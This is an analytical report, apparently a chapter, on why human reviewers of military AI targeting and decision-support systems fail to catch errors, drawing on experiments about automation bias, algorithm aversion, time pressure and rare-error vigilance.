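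These four cases are also a skewed sample, since journalists and inquiries took them up because people died or a crisis seemed close. Nobody writes about an analyst routinely deleting a bad nomination. The successes that become famous are extraordinary, such as that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's warning of an American missile launch to be false and did not pass it on to his superiors. Failures can also go unnoticed when the assessment after a strike relies on the data that produced the error. The true record of human review could therefore be better or worse than these cases suggest. The armed forces hold logs of accepted and rejected proposals that could be used to start finding out.

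## What stops a reviewer from catching the machine's errors?

Armed forces do not publish how many machine errors their reviewers catch, but experimenters can plant errors and count how many are caught. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew some Python six small programming tasks and an AI agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the code contained a mistake that the supplied automatic tests missed. The researchers warned participants that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code, and let them read the code, run their own examples or question the agent. Participants still failed to find and fix the hidden mistake in 43 of 71 attempts at these two tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily found the problem when the tests failed visibly and a comment pointed to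 it.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats this work as signal detection, in which the overseer searches for cues that something is wrong. The cues must be accessible and arrive in time, and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. An analyst may never see a cue if she has only 20 seconds or only the machine's own file. Even when the cue is in front of her, she may miss it if she has just approved 200 correct files or has never built such a file herself.

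### Too little time for the volume

Lavender's list in Gaza had up to 37,000 names, and one officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each he reviewed. At that pace, checking 37,000 names would take about 206 hours, or three weeks of ten-hour days for one person. At 20 minutes a name, it would take about 12,300 hours, or 25 ten-hour days for a team of fifty analysts. An army that cannot spare fifty analysts or wait 25 days has to shorten the check, shorten the list or accept names that nobody has examined.

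The American campaign against Iran involved similar volumes. The Innovator's *Focus On AI* quotes Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at a Washington think tank, as saying that the military was processing roughly 1,000 potential targets a day, with potentially under four hours before the next strike. At that rate, a single reviewer working around the clock would have about 86 seconds per target, even though four hours would be enough to examine one building carefully.

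No armed force relies on a single reviewer. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* disputes the claim that strikes get little or no review, pointing out that analysts, legal teams and commanders all take part. But when people review in sequence, each has to check the whole list. A lawyer who must see all 1,000 targets after the analysts have finished also has 86 seconds for each. Extra reviewers add time per target only if they divide the list. With 42 reviewers on eight-hour shifts, each target could get 20 minutes.

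Earlier vetting also changes the figures, because if staff spent days on a target months before it reached the day's list, the last reviewer may only need to confirm that nothing has changed. That quick check is safe only if the earlier work was sound and someone looks for changes. At Minab, an old classification went through uncorrected.

More time would not solve the whole problem, because people often accept wrong answers even without a time limit. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave volunteers seven reasoning problems in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the first experiment, 238 of the 359 people in the laboratory could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made it answer correctly on some problems and give confident wrong answers on others, at random. People consulted it on about half of the problems. When they consulted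 it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8 percent of the time.

That figure may be inflated, because people who ask for help are more likely to have no answer of their own. Comparing results across all the problems, whether or not people consulted the chatbot, avoids this bias. People without a chatbot got 45.8 percent right. Those with one got 71.0 percent right on problems where it was correct and 31.5 percent where it was wrong, so they did worse with access to bad advice than with no advice. They were also more confident overall, at 77 on a 100-point scale, compared with 65 for people working alone.

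In a second experiment, with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave about half of them only 30 seconds per problem. The limit hardly changed how often people followed wrong advice (72.3 percent of the time with the limit, 74.6 percent without it). But it made them worse at solving problems. On one question that everybody had to answer without the chatbot, 32.6 percent of answers were correct with the limit and 46.9 percent without it. Across the pooled experiments, people under the limit rejected the chatbot's wrong answer and gave the right one in only 6.2 percent of cases, a drop of about 12 points. A target reviewer's task is easier in one respect, because she only has to reject a bad nomination, not find the right target herself.

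A third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether motivation helps. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and they learned immediately whether they had been right. They overrode wrong advice 42.3 percent of the time, against 20.0 percent for the others, but still followed it more often than not. Because the same participants received both the money and the feedback, the experiment cannot separate the two effects. An intelligence analyst has far more at stake than these participants did, but she may never learn whether a name she approved was the right one.

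The programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues had no time limit on each task. Those who dealt with a hidden mistake took 10.8 minutes on average, against 5.8 for those who missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on repairing the code rather than looking for the mistake. They also spent a larger share of their time without typing, 62 percent against 43 percent, which would fit with reading and thinking. A supervisor who measured diligence by activity on the screen would have rated the programmers who missed the mistake as more diligent.

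### Falling vigilance when errors are rare

A reviewer whose machine is nearly always right spends her shift approving correct proposals, so she has good reason to expect the next one to be correct. Psychologists have studied a close equivalent in people who search images for rare things, such as tumours on scans or weapons in luggage. These people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, which *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarises, people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

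The evidence suggests that people miss rare targets because they become reluctant to report them, not because they get bored and stop seeing properly. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It separated sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a target from everything else, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person wants before reporting one. Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, but it raised the criterion by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift. The true shift is probably somewhat smaller, because the smaller studies reported the most extreme results, which suggests that some weaker findings were never published.

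Training does not seem to help much. The meta-analysis found no reliable difference between novices and professionals. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that clinicians reading mammograms missed cancers when 1 percent of cases had one, but found the same cancers when half did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30 percent for radiologists and 95 percent for baggage screeners. Those are the highest reported figures, and rarity is unlikely to be the only cause, since people who smuggle weapons try to hide them.

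Nobody should assume that Wolfe's percentages apply to target review, where the rare thing is a false nomination and the evidence is rarely a single image. If they did apply, the results for 1,000 nominations would be as follows:

| False nominations | Share the reviewer misses | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7 percent | 35 |
| 100 | 16 percent | 16 |
| 10 | 30 percent | 3 |

A more accurate machine would still let fewer errors through, even though its reviewer catches a smaller share of them. It would be dangerous to promise that she will catch the last ten. Judging by the table, the rarity of errors also explains little of what went wrong with Lavender, since its reported error rate of about 10 percent would have given an attentive officer plenty to find.

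Feedback can make the effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in experiments where people learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because hundreds of confirmations that nothing was there showed them how rare the targets were. Shaw and Nave got better results from feedback combined with payment, but their chatbot was wrong about half the time, so the feedback showed people that errors were common. In both settings, people seem to have adjusted to the error rate they observed.

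Reviewers' attention may also fade quickly after a visible failure. The programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the failure and the hidden mistake. The second figure comes from only six people, and some tasks were much harder than others, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Frequent false alarms can also keep a reviewer from catching errors. In Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, describes the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine that often halted with unclear error messages. Operators had to press a key to continue, and because the messages rarely meant anything, they got used to pressing it, by his account dozens or even hundreds of times a day. Six patients received overdoses and three of them died. In one case, an operator restarted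 the machine several times and delivered another overdose each time.

### No independent source to check against

A second source helps a reviewer only if it could have disagreed with the first. Suppose an analyst is checking a house that the software has nominated, and two reports place a militant there. Each kind of report is wrong one time in ten. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong one time in a hundred. If both reports come from the movements of the same phone, both will be wrong one time in ten. Adding five more reports based on that phone would make the file look much better supported but would not reduce the chance of error.

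Annett and Giordano warn that military systems can produce this situation by themselves when they act on "recursively validated data". Agreement between programs that use one another's output then counts as confirmation. To avoid this, an analyst needs outside evidence, such as a new image or a different informant, and a record of which reports share an origin.

Without such a source, a reviewer's honest answer is often "I can't tell". Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still give that answer when an AI offers them another one. In five experiments with 3,132 people, each person got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline any of them. Some could also get advice from a language model. People without AI declined between 17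 and 44 percent of the questions, depending on the experiment and on whether money was at stake. Those who could get AI advice declined between 1 and 8 percent.

They would have done better to decline more often. In the conditions without payment, people with AI advice got 9.2 percent of the answers right, against 27.5 percent for people without it. Some people with advice must have given up a correct answer, or one they could have worked out, for the machine's wrong one. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence without payment was 29.6 out of 100 for people working alone and 75.9 for people with access to advice.

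The researchers then paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, which made declining to answer the safe choice. The penalty had little effect on how often people declined until the researchers repeated the rule before every question. People with AI available then declined 8 percent of questions, up from 2 percent, but people who faced the same penalty without AI declined 41 percent. Results were much the same when the advice appeared automatically, as it might on an analyst's screen.

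These numbers come from questions the AI got wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues chose film details on which their model almost always failed, because following advice that was usually right could simply have been sensible. The study therefore does not show that AI makes people less accurate in general, and the researchers say nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" disappears to the same extent when the advice is usually correct. The participants did not know how the questions had been chosen. Someone who has found chatbots reliable on other subjects has some reason to believe one about a film, so the participants' behaviour was less foolish than the results make it look. But an analyst with a newly installed targeting program is in much the same position, because she does not yet know which questions it gets wrong.

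Neither this study nor Shaw and Nave's tested trained analysts. Unlike someone answering film trivia, a professional analyst has a duty to check answers and usually has more sources to check them against. She may also have a superior waiting for an answer, which could make it harder to say "I can't tell."

### An output whose reasoning cannot be inspected

Some critics think that human review fails even when the reviewer has time, attention and good sources. In *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra*, the neuroscientist Uri Maoz (2026) argues that the belief that people can intervene in an AI-based war is an illusion, because nobody fully understands how these systems work internally. He describes an "intention gap" between what a system calculates and what a human overseer can understand before an attack. On this view, a reviewer who approves a recommendation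 without knowing the system's objective has not approved what the system will do.

*Measure What the Machine Does Not What It Means*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that armed forces are deploying systems they understand imperfectly but recommends judging those systems by what they do. If the software labels a building a military site, an analyst can check the claim by looking at the building, without knowing how the program arrived at it. The reply's example is the Minab school, where an analyst could see the sports field in open satellite imagery without understanding how Maven works internally.

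The reply is right about Minab, and checking an output against the world works well when somebody can observe whether it is true. It works less well for Lavender's scores, because no photograph shows whether a man belongs to an armed group. An officer could look for separate evidence, such as an intercepted order, but if he found none, he would not know whether the score reflected something real or came from a phone that used to belong to somebody else. Knowing which data had produced the score would then matter a great deal.

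Recommendations raise a further difficulty. Suppose a program ranks one of four weapons stores first because destroying it would also make an apartment building collapse and block a road. The analyst can confirm that the store is real and still not know which effects raised its rank, so Maoz's worry applies here. A separate damage estimate would reveal the danger to the apartment building, even if she learned nothing about the program. But checking the recommended target would not tell her why the other three ranked lower, or which options the program never showed her. Opacity therefore makes some errors much harder to catch, but reviewers can still catch others.

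The software's explanations can help a reviewer catch errors, but they can also make wrong answers more convincing. The wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments came with a short rationale, and most people who consulted the chatbot followed them anyway. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce excessive reliance only when checking them is easier than doing the task unaided and the user has a reason to check. A link to the photograph behind a label might meet the first condition, but a page of fluent argument for the label probably would not, since the analyst would have to investigate each step.

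### Loss of skill through disuse

A reviewer learns to recognize a bad target file partly by building files herself. If software takes over that work, she still has to judge the files but no longer gets the practice that prepared her to do so. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this decades ago as one of the ironies of automation. A newcomer may never acquire the skill, because she can review thousands of finished files without having to decide which conflicting reports to leave out.

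More skilled programmers resolved more of the hidden mistakes. Beginners resolved 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not associated with better results. If the same is true of targeting, years of working with the software would not replace knowledge of targeting itself.

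Evidence that people lose such skills by using AI is weaker. Shaw and Nave cite an observational study of endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, whose unaided performance seemed to decline after they had used AI repeatedly, though something else may have changed at the same time. One of the 12 regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed reported getting rusty at coding, but this is only an impression. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* notes that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand on occasion because of this risk.

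Lost skill is also easy to confuse with habit. Spatola reports from his own research that people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their deliberation. When the direct answers were later wrong, that reliance made people worse at detecting even obvious errors. They may still have had the skill but stopped using it. The difference matters to a commander because a warning might restore an analyst's attention within minutes, while relearning how to assess raw intelligence could take months.

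Targeting staff can also lose their skills for reasons unrelated to AI, as Jack Shanahan's complaint about the decline of targeting careers suggests. A military that buys a targeting program because it is short of experienced analysts will also be short of people who can tell when the program is wrong.

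## Do soldiers and officers defer to AI advice or ignore it?

Civilian volunteers often accept a machine's wrong answer, but much of the evidence for this comes from puzzles, programming exercises and film trivia. Soldiers train for the decisions they face and have more to lose from a mistake. Several research teams have therefore tested AI advice on military tasks, sometimes with cadets, trainee officers or serving personnel as participants.

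Studies of deference to AI advice have produced conflicting results. West Point cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as young civilians did. Israeli personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from software than when it came from human officers. Australian trainee officers made similar decisions with or without the software's labels. Volunteers in a Californian drone simulation usually deferred when a robot contradicted them. The studies did not all measure the same thing, which partly explains the conflict.

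### How to measure deference

Researchers can learn little about deference from a single decision. If an officer and her software both classify an aircraft as hostile, she may have followed the software or reached the same view by herself. Experimenters therefore ask participants for a judgment before they see the advice and a final answer afterward. The experimenters know the right answer and deliberately make some of the advice wrong.

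When a question has only two possible answers and the advice contradicts a participant's first answer, either the participant or the advice must be right. Switching from a wrong answer to right advice is justified. Switching from a right answer to wrong advice is unjustified, and this is the error that automation bias produces. A participant who keeps a right answer despite wrong advice is doing what a reviewer is meant to do, while one who keeps a wrong answer despite right advice may be showing algorithm aversion.

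The total number of switches can hide all of this. For example, two groups of analysts might each see 100 aircraft on which the software disagrees with their first answer. The software is correct on 50 of them, and each group switches its answer 30 times.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers before the advice | 50 | 50 |
| Justified switches (50 possible) | 25 | 15 |
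| Unjustified switches (50 possible) | 5 | 15 |
| Right answers after the advice | 70 | 50 |

Groups A and B switched to the software's answer equally often, but group A gained 20 right answers by doing so, while group B gained none because group B introduced a new error for every one it corrected. Group B was as likely to switch when the advice was wrong as when it was right, so its decisions about when to switch were no better than chance. Group A was much better calibrated, although it still rejected half of the software's corrections. Counting only switches would make the two groups look equally deferential.

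Whether reluctance to switch is a fault depends on how good the software is. If the software had been right about 90 of the 100 disagreements, a group that never switched would have ended with 90 wrong answers. Never switching would have been the better choice if the software had been right about only 10. In the aircraft experiments, the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time, and an armed force would be unlikely to buy software that inaccurate.

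Another method is to give some participants advice from a machine and others the same advice from a human. This shows whether people treat the two sources differently, but not whether they trust both too much. An officer who approved every file without reading it would show no automation bias on this measure, because she would also approve the human analyst's files.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

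Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy, judging by the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They first practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then did ten test rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft and parts of the picture hidden.

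After participants gave their first answer, a supposed teammate usually offered an identification, and participants could then change theirs. The text described the teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst that had either completed extensive testing and training or was still going through them. In the remaining rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

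Participants switched in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn scored people's background in AI from their factual knowledge, familiarity and practical experience. Holding other characteristics constant, they estimated that people with the least background switched after AI advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people in the middle of the scale and 16 percent for those at the top. They interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The estimate for the top of the scale is less certain than the rest because few people knew much about AI. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions correctly.

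Difficulty and self-confidence also affected how often people switched their answers after AI advice. They switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds (standard error 0.4). Those who had identified every practice aircraft correctly switched 18 percent of the time, against more than 25 percent for those who had identified none. A description of extensive testing raised switching by 1.7 points (standard error 0.4). Participants switched most often for a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in testing, they switched more often for the algorithm than for the human.

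These percentages include both justified and unjustified switches, so none of them is an error rate. Many participants were also close to guessing. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, and random guessing would have produced 2.5. People who are guessing lose nothing by taking somebody else's guess, so their switching is weak evidence of a bias towards machines.

Horowitz and Kahn report that among people who had done badly in practice and had little background in AI, only about half of the switches that changed the result went from wrong to right. Among those with the most background, the share was nearly 70 percent. Knowledge of AI may have helped people tell good advice from bad, as well as making them switch less. But this comparison, too, depends on the small number of people at the top of the scale.

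#### The same test at West Point

For *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, offering a small amount of course credit, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the 2022 nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

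The most informative results come from the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to work out the right answer. When the AI advice was wrong in these rounds, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1), compared with 18.2 percent for the young civilians (15.0 to 21.3). Both estimates adjust for AI background, attitudes to AI, accuracy in practice, age and sex. The study also gives lower figures, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, but these appear to be shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.

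The gap between cadets and civilians may be wider than the estimates suggest. A participant can switch to wrong advice only if her first answer was right, and cadets probably had more right first answers, since they got 77 percent of the practice aircraft right and the civilians got 52 percent.

Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups were almost equally averse to the algorithm, at 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for civilians, and that aversion was far more common than automation bias. These figures are doubtful. They too seem to be shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, so if the advice was right in about half of those rounds, participants would have rejected correct advice about nine times in ten. The count probably includes rounds in which the algorithm agreed with a participant who was already right, and keeping an answer that the algorithm supports is not a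 sign of aversion. Cadets were also probably right more often to begin with, so similar totals could hide a difference in how often each group rejected a correction.

The cadets paid more attention than the civilians to what they knew about the adviser. Cadets switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when it had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. For civilians, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. The study's summary statistics give higher overall rates of switching, 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for civilians, but civilians still switched more often. Trusting a tested system more is sensible, but it did not help either group here because the well-tested adviser was wrong as often as the other.

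Cadets and civilians each switched almost as often with human advice as with AI advice. Cadets switched in 6.5 percent of rounds with AI advice and 6.1 percent with human advice, while civilians switched in 12.1 percent with AI advice and 11.1 percent with human advice. Much of the apparent deference to AI in this experiment may therefore be deference that people would also show a confident human colleague.

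Kahn and colleagues think military education probably explains why the cadets did better, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and these cadets scored much higher on AI background than the civilians. Once the analysis controlled for group, however, neither AI background nor accuracy during practice predicted who followed wrong advice. The groups also differed in nationality and in the year they took part, and people who apply to West Point may be harder to sway even before they take any classes. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, since participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

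### Approving a strike

*Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, examined decisions about strikes, which are much closer to deciding to kill someone than labelling an aircraft is. Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky of the University of Haifa rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI system used in real targeting, then tested how it affected those decisions in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project as comparing AI tools with conventional intelligence work.

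Shereshevsky summarised the findings for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky (2026) emphasises in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the team found no evidence of automation bias. He gives the direction of these differences but not their size, and he warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

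The finding is important because legal scholars often assume that officers will approve whatever a machine recommends, and this experiment used suitable participants and a realistic screen. But it shows only that participants trusted the software less than they trusted intelligence officers, and they could still have trusted both too much. For example, if they approved 90 percent of the officers' targets and 80 percent of the software's, the experiment would show aversion to the software even if only half the targets were genuine.

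Whether a lower approval rate is good or bad also depends on which targets are rejected. Rejecting more bakeries is good, but rejecting more weapons stores while approving bakeries proposed by a human analyst is bad. To distinguish these cases, an experiment must include targets with known right answers and report justified and unjustified rejections separately.

According to the study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, explanatory features reduced aversion and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. But the gap between two approval rates can also close because officers have become more comfortable with the software, whether or not it is right. Adding explanations only to make officers less averse could therefore increase approvals without reducing mistakes.

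Shereshevsky raises a separate worry that would apply even if officers were cautious about every recommendation. He imagines a traditional process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. If officers rejected nine of every ten targets from the AI system, they would still approve about 1,800 a year. He has no experiment to support this argument, but it shows why an aversion to individual recommendations need not lead to fewer strikes.

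### Shoot or hold fire

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested software that labels objects on a screen. In August and September 2024, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. They played a gunner using a remotely controlled weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission, and they aimed and fired with a mouse. Some civilians in the area were armed, so carrying a weapon did not make someone an enemy. The trainees could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

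In one series of clips, a stranger came out of a cabin and approached the colleagues with either a rifle or a camera. In the other, a stranger walked past them with a gun or a phone. The researchers also varied the clarity of the picture in both series, the stranger's clothing in one, and the stranger's gender in the other. Some clips had correct labels, some had incorrect ones, and some had none. The labels were in the style of Athena AI, an existing object-recognition product. A decision counted as correct if it complied with the law of war and the rules for opening fire.

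The rate of correct decisions did not differ statistically significantly in either series, whether the labels were right, wrong or absent. Dobos and colleagues point out that optimists, who expect such labels to save civilians, and pessimists, who expect soldiers to obey them blindly, both assume that soldiers will pay attention to them.

With 81 participants, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. In the clearer cabin clips, the estimated effect of correct labels was 0.00, with a standard error of 0.21. On the usual interpretation of such a model, the true effect could be anywhere from lowering the odds of a correct decision by about a third to raising them by about half. The estimates for the other clips are even less precise.

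The object in the stranger's hands mattered much more. If the model is an ordinary logit, its estimates for the clearer cabin clips imply that trainees decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when the stranger held a rifle, but only about 29 percent of the time when it was a camera, meaning they usually shot the person holding it. Dobos and colleagues suggest that participants were confident in what they saw. If so, they were confident about clips they often misjudged, and an accurate label did not reliably correct them. For the clips of strangers walking past, the same calculation gives about 95 percent correct decisions, so the labels could have improved accuracy only slightly.

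Dobos and colleagues offer several reasons why the labels had so little influence. Some participants may have ignored the labels because they had been told the labels could be wrong. People may also prefer their own senses to a new and opaque technology. The team tested neither idea, since everyone received the same warning. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues), the team's longer account, limits the conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident about what they see.

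Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, got nearly the opposite result in two experiments, published in 2024 as *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Their participants, who were not a military sample, played drone operators. They saw a rapid series of aerial images, each briefly marked as an enemy or a civilian, and then one of the images again without its mark. They had to remember how it had been marked and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them, and they could change their minds. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers had first shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction a strike can cause.

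The robot's opinions were random, but when it disagreed with participants, they usually reversed both their identification and their decision about whether to fire. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent before the robot spoke to about 50 percent afterwards. A physical robot had no more influence than one on a screen, although participants in the second experiment trusted the most humanlike version slightly more than the least humanlike one.

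The Merced participants had also heard that the robot could be wrong, and this did not stop them from deferring to it, so the similar warning in the Australian study is a less convincing explanation of its result. A more obvious difference is that the Australian trainees could keep watching the stranger while they decided, whereas the Merced participants had to rely on their memory of something they had seen for an instant.

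Officers have also worked with planning software without deferring to it. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes a trial at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, with two teams of eight US Army majors and lieutenant colonels. One team planned an operation by hand and the other used software, including the planning aid CADET. The evaluators had worried that the aids would make officers plan by the book and become predictable to an enemy, but they found no evidence of a "cookbook approach". Only one team used each method, so any difference could have come from the officers themselves.

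### Why the results conflict

No experiment has varied all the conditions that might explain these differences. Researchers have tested some explanations directly, but others only fit the pattern across studies.

| Possible explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People rely on advice more when the task is harder | Tested by Horowitz and Kahn, who found more switching in harder rounds |
| People rely on advice less when they can see the evidence | Conjecture, based on comparing the Australian and Merced experiments |
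| High civilian harm makes people distrust software more | Tested in *Black Box Warfare*, which found the strongest aversion there |
| More detail about a recommendation reduces aversion | Tested in *Black Box Warfare*, which found that it did |
| Military training reduces automation bias | Kahn and colleagues compared trained and untrained groups, but nobody assigned the training at random |
| Time pressure increases reliance | Not tested separately in any of the military experiments |
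| Real operations produce more deference than surveys | Conjecture |

#### Difficulty and access to evidence

These two explanations overlap, since a task is often hard because the person cannot see enough. The aircraft experiments fall between the other two studies in how much people could see, since the picture was partly hidden and visible for a few seconds. People switched far less often in the aircraft experiments than in Merced, where they had nothing left to look at, partly because the Merced figure counts only disagreements.

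Difficulty cannot be the whole explanation. The Australian trainees also watched some lower-resolution clips, for which they should have needed more help, and the labels still made no significant difference. This may be because the trainees could compare each label with the clip they were watching, whereas the Merced robot advised people who were relying on incomplete memories. An experiment could test this by giving one group of soldiers the same advice but letting only half of them replay the video.

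This explanation would also affect how the results apply to targeting. An operator watching a live picture is in a similar position to the Australian trainees. An officer who receives a name and a score from a program such as Lavender has little information of his own to check them against, so he is closer to the Merced participants.

#### Stakes

Participants in *Black Box Warfare* were deciding whether to approve a strike, so distrusting the software also meant killing fewer people. Their choices may therefore reflect reluctance to kill rather than greater caution about AI when more lives depend on it. These motives would lead to different decisions if the software warned that a building was full of civilians, because an officer who distrusted the warning might go ahead with the strike. The Australian trainees did not heed a similar warning when they shot a stranger holding a camera that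 the software had correctly labelled.

In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output and relied on their own mistaken judgment. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003, by contrast, accepted a false identification. Both crews thought they might be killed if they held fire. High stakes may make people favour whichever mistake seems less terrible to them, whatever the machine recommends.

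#### Training and time

Training about AI might teach officers when software fails, while practice in identifying aircraft or reading imagery would help them make better first judgments, which they could then defend. The West Point results don't distinguish between these effects or show whether either would last through years of using the same system. Kahn and colleagues suggest repeating the test with sergeants and more experienced officers, who may be more or less prone to automation bias than cadets.

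Horowitz and Kahn made their rounds harder by cutting the time from 10 seconds to 7 and hiding more of the aircraft, but they report only the combined effect, so their results don't isolate the effect of time pressure. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, a time limit alone hardly changed how often civilians followed wrong advice. Soldiers might react the same way, but an experiment in which every decision takes a few seconds cannot show how a careful officer would respond if her commander cut a day's review to an hour.

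#### From a survey to a campaign

The experiments were short, with the cadets identifying ten aircraft and the Australian trainees watching 12 clips. In the aircraft experiments, the advice was also wrong about half the time. A targeting officer may see hundreds of recommendations from a system that is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If that also applies to targeting, short experiments with poor advice will underestimate how much officers come to defer to AI.

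The order of events also differs. In the aircraft experiments, people had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, so they had their own opinion to defend. An analyst reviewing a nomination usually sees the machine's answer first and may never form a separate one.

Survey participants also answer for themselves, whereas officers work under orders. This could reconcile *Black Box Warfare* with the 20-second checks that one officer described for Lavender. He may have trusted the program less than he would have trusted a colleague but approved its names anyway because the army allowed it. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept. In both explanations, the officer's superiors made the important choice. A procedure that has staff trust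 software more than its accuracy warrants can lead to the same bad approvals as automation bias, even if no officer is biased. Kahn and colleagues propose testing this with teams in a laboratory, where some could follow such a procedure and others could decide for themselves how much to trust the system.

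## Does believing that a human is in control make people ask for less information?

In most experiments on AI advice, participants act as reviewers who see a machine's output and decide whether to accept it. A commander or minister later in the chain usually receives material that a person has already approved. The American officials who prepared to board a Chinese ship in 2026 had a report that looked like an analyst's work, so they treated it like any other. If decision-makers relax because they believe that a person is in control, assuring them that a human is in the loop could weaken the scrutiny that the human is supposed to add.

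A researcher could test this directly by giving decision-makers identical evidence, telling some that a person controls the AI and others that nobody does, and recording how much more they want to know before acting. The researcher would also have to decide what counts as asking for less. For example, an official might hear that software has traced an attack on a power company's network to a foreign government. She has five reports on her desk and can phone the analyst.

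| What "less information" could mean | What the official does |
|---|---|
| Fewer sources | Opens two of the five reports |
| Fewer questions | Does not telephone the analyst |
| Less corroboration | Accepts two reports that both rely on the same server log |
| Lower evidence threshold | Orders a response when she is 60 percent sure, though she would normally wait until she was 80 percent sure |

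She could read all five reports and still order a response when she is only 60 percent confident, or read just two and refuse to act because she is less than 80 percent confident. Whether her decision is correct is a separate question, since the software may have named the right government.

### Whyte's experiments on cyber conflict and crises

The most direct evidence comes from two experiments on how decision-makers respond to AI during a cyber conflict, reported in *Learning to trust Skynet* (Whyte, 2023). People with technical expertise were better at judging how useful and credible a piece of input was. But when decision-makers perceived human agency in the loop, this advantage weakened, even if AI was supplying some of the input, and they were more willing to act on less information.

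That willingness is closest to a lower evidence threshold. It does not show that participants opened fewer reports, asked fewer questions, or made worse decisions. A lower threshold would improve the decisions of someone who is too cautious.

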